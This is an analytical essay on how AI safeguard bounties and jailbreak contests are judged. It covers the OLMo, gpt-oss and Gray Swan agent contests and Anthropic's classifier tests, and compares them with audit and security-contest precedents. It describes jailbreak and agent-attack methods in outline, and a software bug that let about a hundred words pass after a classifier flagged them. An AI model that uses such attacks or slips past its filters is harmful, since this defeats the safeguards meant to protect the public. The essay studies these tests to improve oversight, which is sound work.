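An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence on what happens when a company pays its own inspector. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system on 473 factories, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

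They randomly assigned about half of the factories to new rules. Each got a randomly assigned auditor, whom the researchers paid a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably less than an honest audit cost. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

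The old system produced very unreliable reports. Auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of factories as over the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found 59% over it. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that would pass without attracting attention.

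Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories that weren't paying them. This suggests that the incentives changed how firms behaved, rather than just attracting more honest firms. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the reductions concentrated in the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some false reporting continued, as 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

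Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a factory could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random.

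A bounty could copy each part, with some difficulty:

| Change in Gujarat | Version for a safeguard bounty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | An outside body picks the judges from an approved list | Few people can assess dangerous biology and have permission to see it |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Developers pay into a fund, and judges earn the same whether the entrant wins or loses | Someone must persuade developers to contribute |
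| Back-checks of 20% of readings | A second judge regrades a random share of entries, including rejected ones | More people see hazardous answers |
| Bonus for accuracy | Judges earn more when their verdicts match the regrading | Two judges can agree and both be wrong |

Back-checks look like the most promising of these. They would be easier than in Gujarat, because a transcript stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. If a bounty drew only a few serious entries, all of them could be regraded.

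The analogy is limited in two ways. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution themselves, whereas HackerOne hosts Anthropic's bounty and leaves the grading to Anthropic. Paying HackerOne from a central pool would therefore change little unless HackerOne also judged the submissions. The factories also had to meet pollution limits set by public authorities, while a bounty's sponsor writes its own success criterion. If that criterion is lenient, even an honest judge would produce a flattering result.

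Bounties have an advantage over audits because a losing entrant has seen the model's output and has a financial reason to challenge a false verdict. In Gujarat's old audit system, nobody had much to gain from exposing a false reading. Confidentiality agreements remove most of that advantage by stopping the entrant from complaining to anyone outside the programme.

Platforms may also care more about their reputations than Gujarat's audit firms did, because there are only a few large platforms, while 42 audit firms took part in the experiment's first year. Duflo and colleagues accept that inspectors in concentrated markets have better incentives. They add that, judging by recent American history, even very concentrated markets need a regulator's oversight to keep reporting reliable.

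The regulator is the hardest part to copy. It could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off, including for skipping an audit. AI developers run their safeguard bounties voluntarily. If a platform insisted on assigning the judges and regrading rejected entries, a developer that objected could host its next bounty itself.

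## The case for outside judges

A platform that depends on sponsors for its income can't force them to accept a verdict. Some critics therefore want someone the developer can't overrule to decide what an entry must achieve to win and whether a given entry has achieved it.

Giving outsiders only one of these decisions may not help much. If the developer wrote the strictest of the three rules, even an independent judge would award nothing to the hypothetical entrant who got nine answers out of ten. If outsiders wrote a generous rule but the developer graded the answers, it could still reject several as too vague.

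### Who would decide instead

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, developed one version of this idea in the first half of 2023, before Anthropic's August 2024 round. In its preferred design, an independent organisation or a government defines dangerous behaviour in advance and pays members of the public who can elicit it from publicly available models. The developer would no longer be the judge's customer, so the judge would have no commercial reason to please it. Rethink Priorities envisaged single prizes of up to $1 million, but a trial would have to offer much less because it estimated that one would cost no more than $500,000.

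Rethink Priorities argues for outside funding partly because it expects market forces to fund less work against catastrophic misuse than society would want. It also worries about the incentives of testers who are paid by the developer or who evaluate their colleagues' work. Adam Gleave, who later co-wrote the complaint about secret rubrics, told the report's author that avoiding such incentives was one of the largest benefits of bounties. A bounty loses part of that benefit when the developer judges it.

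An early contest at OpenAI shows what the report was meant to improve on. In 2022 OpenAI asked the public for examples of bad answers from ChatGPT. It received 1,500 entries, and an internal panel awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. OpenAI had not released the entries when the report came out. One researcher thought none of them had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable. The researcher blamed mistakes in how the company had set up the contest, so this isn't evidence that the internal panel judged badly.

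Rethink Priorities also wants judges to publish entries by default and publicly justify any decision to withhold one. Otherwise, a bounty could leave the public worse informed than no bounty, because people who would have posted a jailbreak online might sell it to the developer and keep quiet.

A newer proposal would send reports of AI flaws to more organizations, but wouldn't change who judges them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found that many researchers didn't know about Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting channels, and that only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The team built a form that can send one report to several developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies at once.

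A developer takes a bigger risk by dismissing a report that a coordinating body already has. But entrants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounties couldn't send their findings to such a body without permission, because their confidentiality agreements cover what they find. It is also a bad idea to send a working biological jailbreak to many recipients.

### Testing OLMo against its own documentation

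In August 2024, hackers at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. AI Village, a volunteer group that runs AI events at the conference, hosted the event. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

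The organisers gave entrants OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. An entrant won by showing that the card needed to change. According to the card, for example, OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer wouldn't contradict that claim, so an entrant had to find a type of question on which OLMo failed more often than the card stated. As AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains, anyone who tries 100 prompts on a system that behaves properly 99% of the time should expect a failure.

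This format takes some discretion away from the developer, which has to commit to a claim before anyone attacks it. A safeguard bounty could start from a published claim that no single technique gets more than two of ten forbidden questions answered, and pay anyone who proved it false. But the developer would still write the claim and could make it very modest. The organisers of the OLMo bounty deliberately wrote claims too ambitious for the model to meet, which a company selling a product is unlikely to do.

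The format also lets the developer correct the model card without changing the model. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), won the prize for the best single submission by showing that OLMo gave legal advice and described laws that don't exist. Shea-Blymyer recounts in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* (2024) that the judges responded by adding a warning to the model card. A warning is a reasonable response when the user is an honest lawyer, but it won't stop somebody who wants to build a weapon.

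The judges weren't really outsiders, because they came from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation that worked with the Allen Institute on OLMo's safety programme. AI Village had promised independent experts to settle disputes, and its *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* described the judges as "first line adjudicators" and showed an appeal to the organisers. McGregor and colleagues, most of whom worked for the two organisations on the panel, mention volunteers who helped entrants improve their reports but don't mention any appeal.

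The panel also changed the rules during the contest. After half a day, it raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 tier for single prompts that made the model misbehave. It then regraded every report and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because people could mass-produce jailbreaks, the panel excluded them from the $50 tier from then on. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on them, although he adapted and earned $2,350. The panel had sensible reasons and was mostly generous, but entrants had no way to hold it to the original terms. A developer with a product to protect could use the same freedom to change the rules to entrants' disadvantage.

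The OLMo bounty also supports part of the case for developers. While processing reports, the panel discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set more permissively than anyone intended. Outside judges reading transcripts might have seen that the safeguard failed without learning why. They would need someone at the developer to answer their questions, though that person wouldn't need a vote.

### Sharing the panel with other laboratories

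A year later, OpenAI gave outsiders most of the seats on a judging panel. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run, and offered $500,000 for new flaws in it through Kaggle, a data science contest website. The competition's page, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), lists seven judges. Three worked for OpenAI, and the other four were Joseph Bloom of the AI Security Institute, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and the researcher Neel Nanda. The outsiders could have outvoted OpenAI's judges if each judge had one vote, but the page doesn't describe how the panel combined scores or settled disagreements.

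Each team could submit up to five flaws. The judges scored each one from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and the insight behind the method. The page explains some of the scores. For example, a flaw that affects millions of people gets a 5 for breadth, and one that affects billions gets a 10. Other scores depend much more on taste. For novelty, a judge had to distinguish a new combination of known elements, worth 2, from a "substantially new pathway", worth 5. Marks is one of the competition's listed authors, so somebody from outside OpenAI may have helped write these rules.

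Sources disagree about the number of entries. A copy of the competition page lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from a German research centre whose member did well in the contest, gives more than 5,900 participants and over 600 ranked entries. ndurner, an entrant who presented at the closing workshop, also reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The figure of 207 probably dates from before the deadline. Ten winners, about one for every 60 submissions, were due $50,000 each.

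OpenAI had promised prizes to the ten best entries, so the judges had no pass mark to raise and there was little chance of a null result. They chose the winners without ruling on whether the model had failed. This format removes the sponsor's main temptation to cheat, but it also makes the result a poor measure of safety, since a very safe model and a very unsafe one would both have produced ten winners.

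Outsiders could check these verdicts unusually well. Entrants had to keep their files private only until the deadline, and anyone with a suitable computer could run the model and try to reproduce a flaw. OpenAI could be this open partly because it had already released the model, and partly because the contest focused on problems such as deception and sabotage rather than biological weapons, for which it couldn't ask entrants to publish working instructions.

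### Pooling the money and the models

Developers had less control over a competition that Gray Swan, which hosts contests in attacking AI systems, ran in March and April 2025. It tested AI agents (models that can use tools to carry out tasks) in 44 simulated jobs. Entrants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a joint paper by Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, roughly 3.4%, succeeded.

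The AI Security Institute sponsored the contest alongside developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers were so helping to pay for tests of their own models, but none controlled the contest. The organisers wrote the scenarios and the success criteria, and the British and American government institutes coordinated the judging. The organisers hid the models' names from entrants, so nobody could single out a company they disliked.

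The published results ranked the models by name, and Anthropic's did best. Anthropic was a sponsor, but so were OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models did worse. If several rivals pay into the same fund, each has a reason to object when the judges favour another sponsor.

An automated AI judge gave the first verdict on each attempt, and the government's experts stepped in only when an appeal needed detailed review. Entrants had a reason to appeal a wrongful rejection but no reason to report a wrongful win, so appeals would tend to correct mistakes that helped the developers and miss those that helped the entrants. The researchers later used a stricter automated judge to filter attacks for a permanent benchmark, presumably because they thought the original one had let some weak entries through.

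| | OLMo, 2024 | gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | Gray Swan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | AI Village promised the bounties; original funder not stated | OpenAI | AI Security Institute and several developers |
| Host | AI Village | OpenAI, on Kaggle | Gray Swan |
| Success criterion | A three-part rubric, applied to OLMo's model card | Scoring scales on OpenAI's competition page; an Anthropic researcher is among the page's authors | The organisers' criteria for 44 scenarios |
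| Judge | Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes | Three people from OpenAI and four outsiders | Automated judge, with appeals to government experts |
| Publication | AI Village promised to release everything; the panel co-wrote a paper | Entrants' write-ups and files; a workshop | A paper by Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute |
| Entrants | 495 | More than 5,900 | Almost 2,000 |
| Entries | 200 reports | More than 600 submissions | About 1.8 million attempts |
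| Awards | $7,400 of $10,000 | Ten prizes of $50,000 | $171,800 pool, split across several leaderboards |

Gray Swan's contest comes closest to what the critics want, but its judges had an easier job than those in a biological bounty. An automated judge can often detect whether an agent bought a forbidden item or opened a file it shouldn't have. Judging whether four paragraphs about a pathogen would help a novice takes much more knowledge.

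### Finding judges who know enough and owe nothing

Few people can make that assessment. The OLMo judges had trouble even with easier subjects. They had to find out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, and they consulted legal experts. They also began to require entries in English because they struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. McGregor and colleagues think the panel coped partly because the entrants were hackers with similar experience, and they expect a broader public to send in reports that need more specialised judges.

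But this was largely the developer's own panel, so its difficulties don't show that outsiders would do worse. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and SecureBio on its threat model, and experts like these could also judge entries. The more serious difficulty is finding experts who don't also want consulting work from AI developers.

Judges from rival laboratories understand the technology, but they have their own interests. Someone from Anthropic might like to see an OpenAI model fail, or might be lenient because they expect OpenAI's staff to judge Claude next time. It's hard to predict which motive would be stronger, and both could influence the same panel. Their effect on the Kaggle contest was limited because OpenAI was going to award ten prizes anyway. In an ordinary safeguard bounty, one judge's vote could decide whether the developer gets to announce a null result.

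A sponsor could reduce this problem by excluding employees of rival developers, or by publishing each judge's scores and reasons with hazardous details removed. Government experts have no competing product, though they rely on developers for early access to models. Non-profits can be close to a developer too, as UL Research Institutes was in the OLMo bounty. I don't think any of these groups is neutral enough to judge alone, but a mixed panel would make it harder for one interest to control the verdict.

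### Time and dangerous material

Outside judging can be slow. According to CSET (2024), the OLMo judges worked nonstop all weekend to evaluate every report by hand. McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. To save time, the judges began with quick checks and sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was too minor. The Kaggle judges had 16 days, or about five submissions per judge per day if only one judge read each of the 600. Even that schedule was tight, because a panel is only worth having if several judges read each entry.

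A biological bounty would probably attract far fewer serious entries, and the developer could start on the repair while the judges deliberated. Slow judging would do more harm to the entrants' work than to the repair. Shea-Blymyer first submitted eight prompts about legal advice and heard that he was close but needed 20. He wrote another 12 and won. If that answer had taken two weeks, the conference would have been over. A developer's staff could give entrants such quick, informal advice and leave the final decision to the panel.

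The most serious objection to outside judges is that they would have access to dangerous material. AI Village planned to publish every report, every appeal and all of OLMo's output, which would be reckless in a contest about pathogens. Even if nothing is published, each additional judge is another person who could leak an answer or lose a laptop containing one.

An entrant who wins a biological bounty has already seen the dangerous answers, often on their own computer. If the developer trusts dozens of vetted strangers to try to obtain this material, it can probably trust three more vetted people to read it. Rethink Priorities suggests background checks and confidentiality contracts for entrants with special access, and points to a similar approach in "Hack the Pentagon", the US Defense Department's bug bounty. It also proposes supervised rooms where testers could inspect a model's inner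 workings without taking anything away. Judges could read winning entries under the same conditions. They would need the right to announce their verdict without the developer's consent, but not the right to publish the answers.

### The evaluators promised in September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to bring in outsiders for a broader purpose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers accept embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match the commitment.

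As of early October 2026, neither company appears to have named its evaluators or said whether they will test safeguards, let alone judge bounties. The pledges came less than a month ago, so this isn't evidence of bad faith.

Evaluators working inside a company could overcome several objections to outside judges. They could read the rubric and the full threat model, ask engineers why a filter failed, and examine dangerous answers without taking them off the premises. They might also be less independent than a government institute, especially if the company chooses them, pays them and can dismiss them. If an evaluator regraded rejected entries but needed Anthropic's permission to report a disagreement, Anthropic would still make the final decision.

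## The case that no prize contest can certify a safeguard

Independent judges could make sure that a good entry wins, but they would help much less if nobody submitted one. A contest without a winner looks the same whether the safeguard was strong or the entrants were weak, few or badly informed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made this case against prize contests in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998). Companies at the time offered money to anyone who could break their product, then treated the lack of a winner as proof that it was secure.

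### Why the lack of a winner means so little

Schneier first objects that contests are generally unfair. When cryptographers study a cipher, they assume that the attacker knows everything about it except the secret, and they count any weakness as a finding, even one with no practical use yet. Most contest sponsors hide the design and pay for only one kind of break. In the mid-1980s, the designers of the FEAL cipher offered a prize to the first person to decipher a message encrypted with it. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other methods.

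This complaint applies only partly to AI safeguards. Someone trying to jailbreak Claude at home can't read the classifier's code either, so a bounty that hides the code isn't unfair in the same way. But a real attacker can use any number of prompts in any application, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty paid its top prize for a single prompt in one application.

Schneier also objects that nobody controls the analysis. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, the sponsor can't honestly claim 1,000 hours of analysis, because the ten may all have tried the same things and some may be incompetent.

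The third problem is that prizes rarely pay enough for the work. Schneier valued a competent analyst's time at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize paid for two weeks. At double his rate, to allow for inflation, OpenAI's top prize of $50,000 pays for five weeks. But an entrant with a one in ten chance of winning it would earn only $5,000 on average, or 20 hours' pay. Schneier thought good analysts would rather do paid work or study systems they could publish a paper about, and that they didn't trust unknown companies to judge the results fairly.

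A 1998 reply on the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, added that someone who finds a break may keep quiet, wait for the product to ship and earn far more than the prize.

Schneier concludes that surviving a contest doesn't show that a product is secure. He imagines offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his home and steals a book. If nobody claims the money, perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or one broke in and decided to come back when there was something better to steal.

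An independent judge would solve some of these problems:

| Schneier's premise | What an independent judge could repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Contests are unfair | The judge could write a broader success criterion and reward partial breaks | Only the developer can give entrants access to the system and explain how it works |
| Nobody controls the analysis | Very little | The host would have to record who tried, for how long and by what methods |
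| Prizes don't match the work | Skilled people might enter if they trusted the verdict | The prize may still be too small, and losers still earn nothing |
| An unbroken product may not be secure | Nothing | Nobody can judge an attack that nobody submitted |

### The music industry's watermarks

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of more than 200 companies and organisations, invited the public to attack six technologies meant to stop music piracy. Four were watermarks, inaudible signals hidden in a recording so that players could enforce copying rules. SDMI's open letter, which BetaNews' *Help Wanted* (2000) reprinted, offered up to $10,000 to anyone who could "remove the watermark or defeat the other technology".

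Craver, McGregor and colleagues, mostly from Princeton and Rice universities, took up the challenge. In *Reading Between the Lines*, they say they defeated all four watermarks. Their evidence was that SDMI's own automated checker, known as the oracle, had confirmed each attack.

SDMI then applied more tests. Human listeners had to find the sound quality acceptable, the attack had to work on three different songs, and the entrant had to supply technical documentation. Winners also had to sign a confidentiality agreement to collect the money. Craver and colleagues gave up the prize so they could publish, and they understood that SDMI no longer considered them entrants.

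In November SDMI's director said that three of the six technologies had apparently survived, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). Two were watermarks, and Salon's *SDMI* (2000) shows that both passed narrowly. The oracle had accepted attacks on both, but Verance's watermark survived because the listening test went two votes to one against the attacker, and Blue Spike's survived because the attack failed on one or two of the three songs.

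These extra tests were reasonable for awarding a prize. A pirate wants music that sounds good and a method that works on more than one song, just as a novice using a jailbreak needs answers to more than one question. But an attack that works on one song out of three is still a good reason to worry about the watermark. Even the founder of Blue Spike told Salon he wasn't sure SDMI was judging sound quality by the right standard.

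Independent judges might have reversed the vote on Verance, but they couldn't have supplied the information that entrants lacked. Craver and colleagues complain that SDMI told entrants less than a real pirate would know. It provided no music samples for one of the technologies, and the oracle for another was broken throughout the contest. A pirate could have bought a player and experimented with it.

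SDMI eventually paid two hackers $5,000 each for breaking the same technology, according to HITS Daily Double, a jokey music trade site. SDMI kept that technology under consideration, although a press report at the launch, preserved by Information Security News, had said that any cracked version would be eliminated.

The researchers planned to present their paper in April 2001. SDMI's secretary, Matthew Oppenheim, warned them in a letter that they could face legal action if they did. He argued that any information that might help people remove Verance's watermark would "seriously jeopardize" it (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*). Five months earlier, SDMI had counted the attack on that watermark as a failure. In May, SDMI reconfirmed Verance's technology as its standard (Stereophile, *Verance Reconfirmed as SDMI Standard*).

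### The "unhackable" wallet

In July 2018, Bitfi began selling a $120 device for storing cryptocurrency. John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, promoted it as the "world's first unhackable device" and promised $100,000 to anyone who could hack it (Reisinger, 2018, *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His 'Unhackable' Crypto-Wallet*). Bitfi soon offered $250,000 of its own, which The Register (2018) presumed was meant to sell more wallets.

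To win the bounty, an entrant had to get the money out of a special wallet supplied by Bitfi, although McAfee's promise sounded as if any hack would do. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners called the bounty "something of sham" because it covered such a specific scenario. In *Hacking the Bitfi. Part 1*, Munro (2018) was more interested in whether someone could tamper with a wallet before it reached its owner. Bitfi had told customers that nobody could do this in a way that put their money at risk.

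RICentral's *"Unhackable" BitFi crypto wallet has been hacked* reports that researchers soon got into the device's operating system, and that hackers eventually recovered the passphrase that controls the owner's money. Bitfi replied that this didn't meet the bounty's terms. One critic, Daniel Gallagher, said there was no evidence that Bitfi had ever sent a researcher the special wallet needed to win. If he was right, nobody could have won, however weak the device was.

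Bitfi announced a second bounty of $10,000. According to CryptoGlobe's *John McAfee-Backed BitFi Hardware Wallet Is Not a High Integrity Device* (2018), the entrant had to modify the device's built-in software and then connect to Bitfi's online dashboard. This was closer to what the researchers were doing, but the prize was 4% of the first.

An honest outside judge would also have had to refuse to pay the $250,000, because the researchers hadn't met the written terms. To get a different result, the judge would have needed the power to rewrite the scope, or at least to stop Bitfi from calling the wallet unhackable based on such a narrow test.

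### The Swiss ballot box

Switzerland came much closer to independent judging in 2019. The federal government and the cantons made Swiss Post, the national postal company, open its new internet voting system to a public intrusion test before anyone could vote with it. They set the requirements, contributed 250,000 francs and hired a security firm, SCRT, to enrol entrants and assess their reports. A committee of officials supervised the test. The Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), records no disagreement over any assessment.

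Entrants had four weeks to attack Swiss Post's voting infrastructure. The rules barred them from attacking voters' own computers, the cantons' systems or the printers of voting papers, and from trying to trick people. The top rewards, 30,000 to 50,000 francs, were for changing votes without voters or auditors noticing, according to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*.

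Nearly 3,200 people registered, but only 80 sent in reports. SCRT accepted 16 of their 173 reports, all about minor departures from good practice, and Swiss Post paid out 2,000 francs in total. Nobody broke into the system or changed a vote.

While the test was running, three researchers read the system's source code, which Swiss law had required Swiss Post to publish, and found a way to change votes undetectably. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), Lewis, Pereira and Teague explain that they hadn't enrolled in the test and had downloaded the code from an unofficial source. In slides from a later talk, Lewis (2019) says they decided not to sign any non-disclosure agreement but told Swiss Post about the flaw as a courtesy.

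The flaw was in the part of the system that keeps votes secret. Several servers shuffle the encrypted votes in turn, and each must produce a mathematical proof that it hasn't altered any. Lewis and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could swap votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Scytl, which supplied the software, had a formal proof that the whole system was secure, but it relied on the assumption that this part was sound.

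The top rewards were for undetectable vote changes, but the researchers hadn't attacked the running system, so their discovery fell outside the test. In total, researchers found three major flaws in the published material, one of which affected a system that four cantons were already using.

Swiss Post pointed out in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would need control of its secure infrastructure and help from several insiders, but the proofs were supposed to protect voters from dishonest insiders. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl hadn't fully corrected it.

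When the test ended, Swiss Post announced the result under the headline *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) and withdrew its system from the vote in May. Both claims in the headline were accurate, but the public might have heard only that the ballot box wasn't hacked if Swiss law hadn't required Swiss Post to publish the code.

An independent judge couldn't have prevented this, because the test's judging was already largely independent. The officials asked entrants whether a stranger could break in, but the most serious problem was what an insider could do.

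The test may still have helped indirectly. In March the government's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) said testers had found the flaw during the test, but the final report says the discoveries weren't directly linked to the test. It also says publicity about the test probably led more people to read the code.

### Finding flaws and certifying their absence

People who run bounties can accept all of this and reply that a bounty is meant to find flaws, not to certify that none are left. In its safeguards report, Anthropic treats its bounty as a source of early warning, which is useful even if the bounty doesn't warn of every flaw. Schneier largely agrees, saying that well-run contests can provide useful information.

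Swiss Post's later experience supports this reply. The Chancellery's final report had called the source-code findings the most useful and suggested rewarding such work in future. Swiss Post later ran a private bounty that covered the system's cryptography. According to Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme*, the bounty paid researchers €49,450 and uncovered, among other problems, a way for an attacker to learn undetected how a particular person had voted.

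Schneier and his colleagues offered their own prize of $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, a cipher they had designed, however minor the weakness. They published the full design and didn't define a winning attack in advance. Schneier considered this fair even though the designers were the sponsors, which suggests that he cared more about open rules than about who judged. Like OpenAI's Kaggle contest, it couldn't end in a null result that the designers might advertise.

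Sponsors don't always stick to the reply that a bounty only looks for flaws. A sponsor who gives that reply can't then cite the lack of a winner to certify the safeguard.

Swiss Post has come close to using public hacking tests to certify its voting system. Its 2022 annual report said that 3,400 hackers had tried to break into the system and that Swiss Post was pleased with the "happy outcome: nobody succeeded". In August 2026 it published the results of another test on its media blog under the headline "Hacker test passed" (Dauner, 2026). By "passed", Swiss Post meant that nobody had found a critical flaw. The test had turned up six less serious flaws, including one of high severity that could have made the voting server unavailable.

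Dauner also stresses that participation was much higher than in 2025, with visits from 5,479 internet addresses, up from 2,600. This is the uncontrolled analysis Schneier complained about, because an address could belong to an expert who worked for three weeks or to someone who looked at the page once. Swiss Post let the 20 selected testers examine the system in more detail, and their work is probably better evidence, though Dauner doesn't say how long they spent on it.

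AI developers make similar claims. Sharma and colleagues cited the lack of a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first classifier test as evidence that the classifiers were robust, and Anthropic has since claimed a null result for Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models. Such results are some evidence of robustness if capable people tried hard under realistic rules. But a critic who doubts Swiss Post's result can read the source code and look for what the contest missed. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's classifiers that way, so they depend much more on the contest.

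## What counted as a win in Anthropic's two classifier tests

In 2024, Anthropic ran a private bounty on a prototype classifier and reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, it opened a public challenge on related classifiers and announced that one team had found one. Both announcements are accurate by the definitions Anthropic used, but each test would have had several winning entries under other reasonable definitions.

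### The prototype test of 2024

About 800 people applied to the private bounty, most through the August 2024 announcement. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, score the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 people. They counted 183 of these as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

Over two months, the entrants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The announcement had also mentioned cyber attacks, but none of the questions concerned them. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it answered. Staff at HackerOne, the host, graded the reports by running Claude with rubrics that Anthropic, the sponsor, had written. For most of the programme, entrants who fell short could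 find out which of their answers had passed and then try once more.

Anthropic usually describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, the low end of its estimate. The researchers counted the blocks of time in which each entrant sent queries, then used 69 entrants' self-reported hours to set the length of a block. This gave a best estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That is about 26 hours per active entrant, though the researchers warn that entrants may have overstated their hours.

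HackerOne received 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues set aside 28 of them, mostly because they were invalid or covered the wrong subject. None of the remaining 85 answered all ten questions, even at the lower of two standards, which required half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Nine answered more than six at that standard. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five, though the best entrant reached six by combining several reports.

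The test ended without a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid participants $95,000 in total. More than $90,000 of that was for partial jailbreaks, at prices the company had set, and almost $3,000 was for filling in surveys about the hours they spent.

### Nine reports that might have won

The rule requiring entrants to get all ten questions answered was stricter than either definition in Anthropic's papers. At half detail, the nine best reports would all have met the later definition, which requires only a majority. At full detail, none of the 85 reports would have met it, because none got more than five of the ten questions answered. The 2024 test therefore produced either no universal jailbreaks or at least nine, depending on the fraction of questions and the level of detail required.

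Sharma and colleagues gave a good reason not to take the nine at face value. They read the high-scoring answers and found that many contained the rubric's key words but would have been much less useful to an attacker than the unguarded model's answers. They concluded that entrants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the safeguards. This is plausible, and they published two examples. But the sponsor's researchers were discounting answers that had passed the sponsor's own standard. An outside judge might have discounted the same ones, or might have counted a few of the nine.

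Requiring all ten answers also gives the hardest question a lot of weight. Only four reports answered it at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so the hardest question alone was enough to stop at least 81 of the 85 reports from winning. That is how the test should work if every route to a weapon passes through that step, but if an attacker could skip the step or look it up elsewhere, the null result depended heavily on a question that didn't matter much. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

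The programmer Simon Willison objected to the criterion on his blog the day Anthropic published the results. He was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a technique that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's paper reports the partial successes in detail, but they don't appear in the claim that most people would remember.

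Whether partial successes matter depends on how many steps an attacker has to complete. Sharma and colleagues built a simple model in which a novice has a 95% chance of completing a step with a fully detailed answer and a 50% chance with a half-detailed one. They assumed the safeguard let an attacker as good as their best entrant get full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest. For a 50-step process, they calculated that the safeguard cut the chance of finishing by a factor of about 100,000.

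For a process with ten steps, the same assumptions give a much less reassuring result. The chance of finishing falls from about 60% to about 7%, which is a worthwhile reduction but still an unacceptable risk for a weapon. Willison's objection is therefore stronger for shorter processes. The model also assumes that every step is equally hard and that a novice who makes a mistake can't recover by asking again. Sharma and colleagues call it illustrative and say that real novices probably could recover from some errors.

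### The report that Anthropic set aside

One entry in the 2024 test initially looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the classifier had correctly flagged the dangerous answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software had let entrants receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the flag. They attributed the apparent success to this mistake and didn't count it as a universal jailbreak.

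That was the right decision for a paper about how well classifiers recognise dangerous text. It is harder to defend if the question is whether the system was safe. The missing hundred words are just as useful to a novice whether or not the classifier detected them, and a company that deploys a classifier also deploys the software around it. Sharma and colleagues disclosed the mistake and said it showed why people should test both. But the sponsor decided which of the two its bounty had tested, and did so after receiving an entry that might have won.

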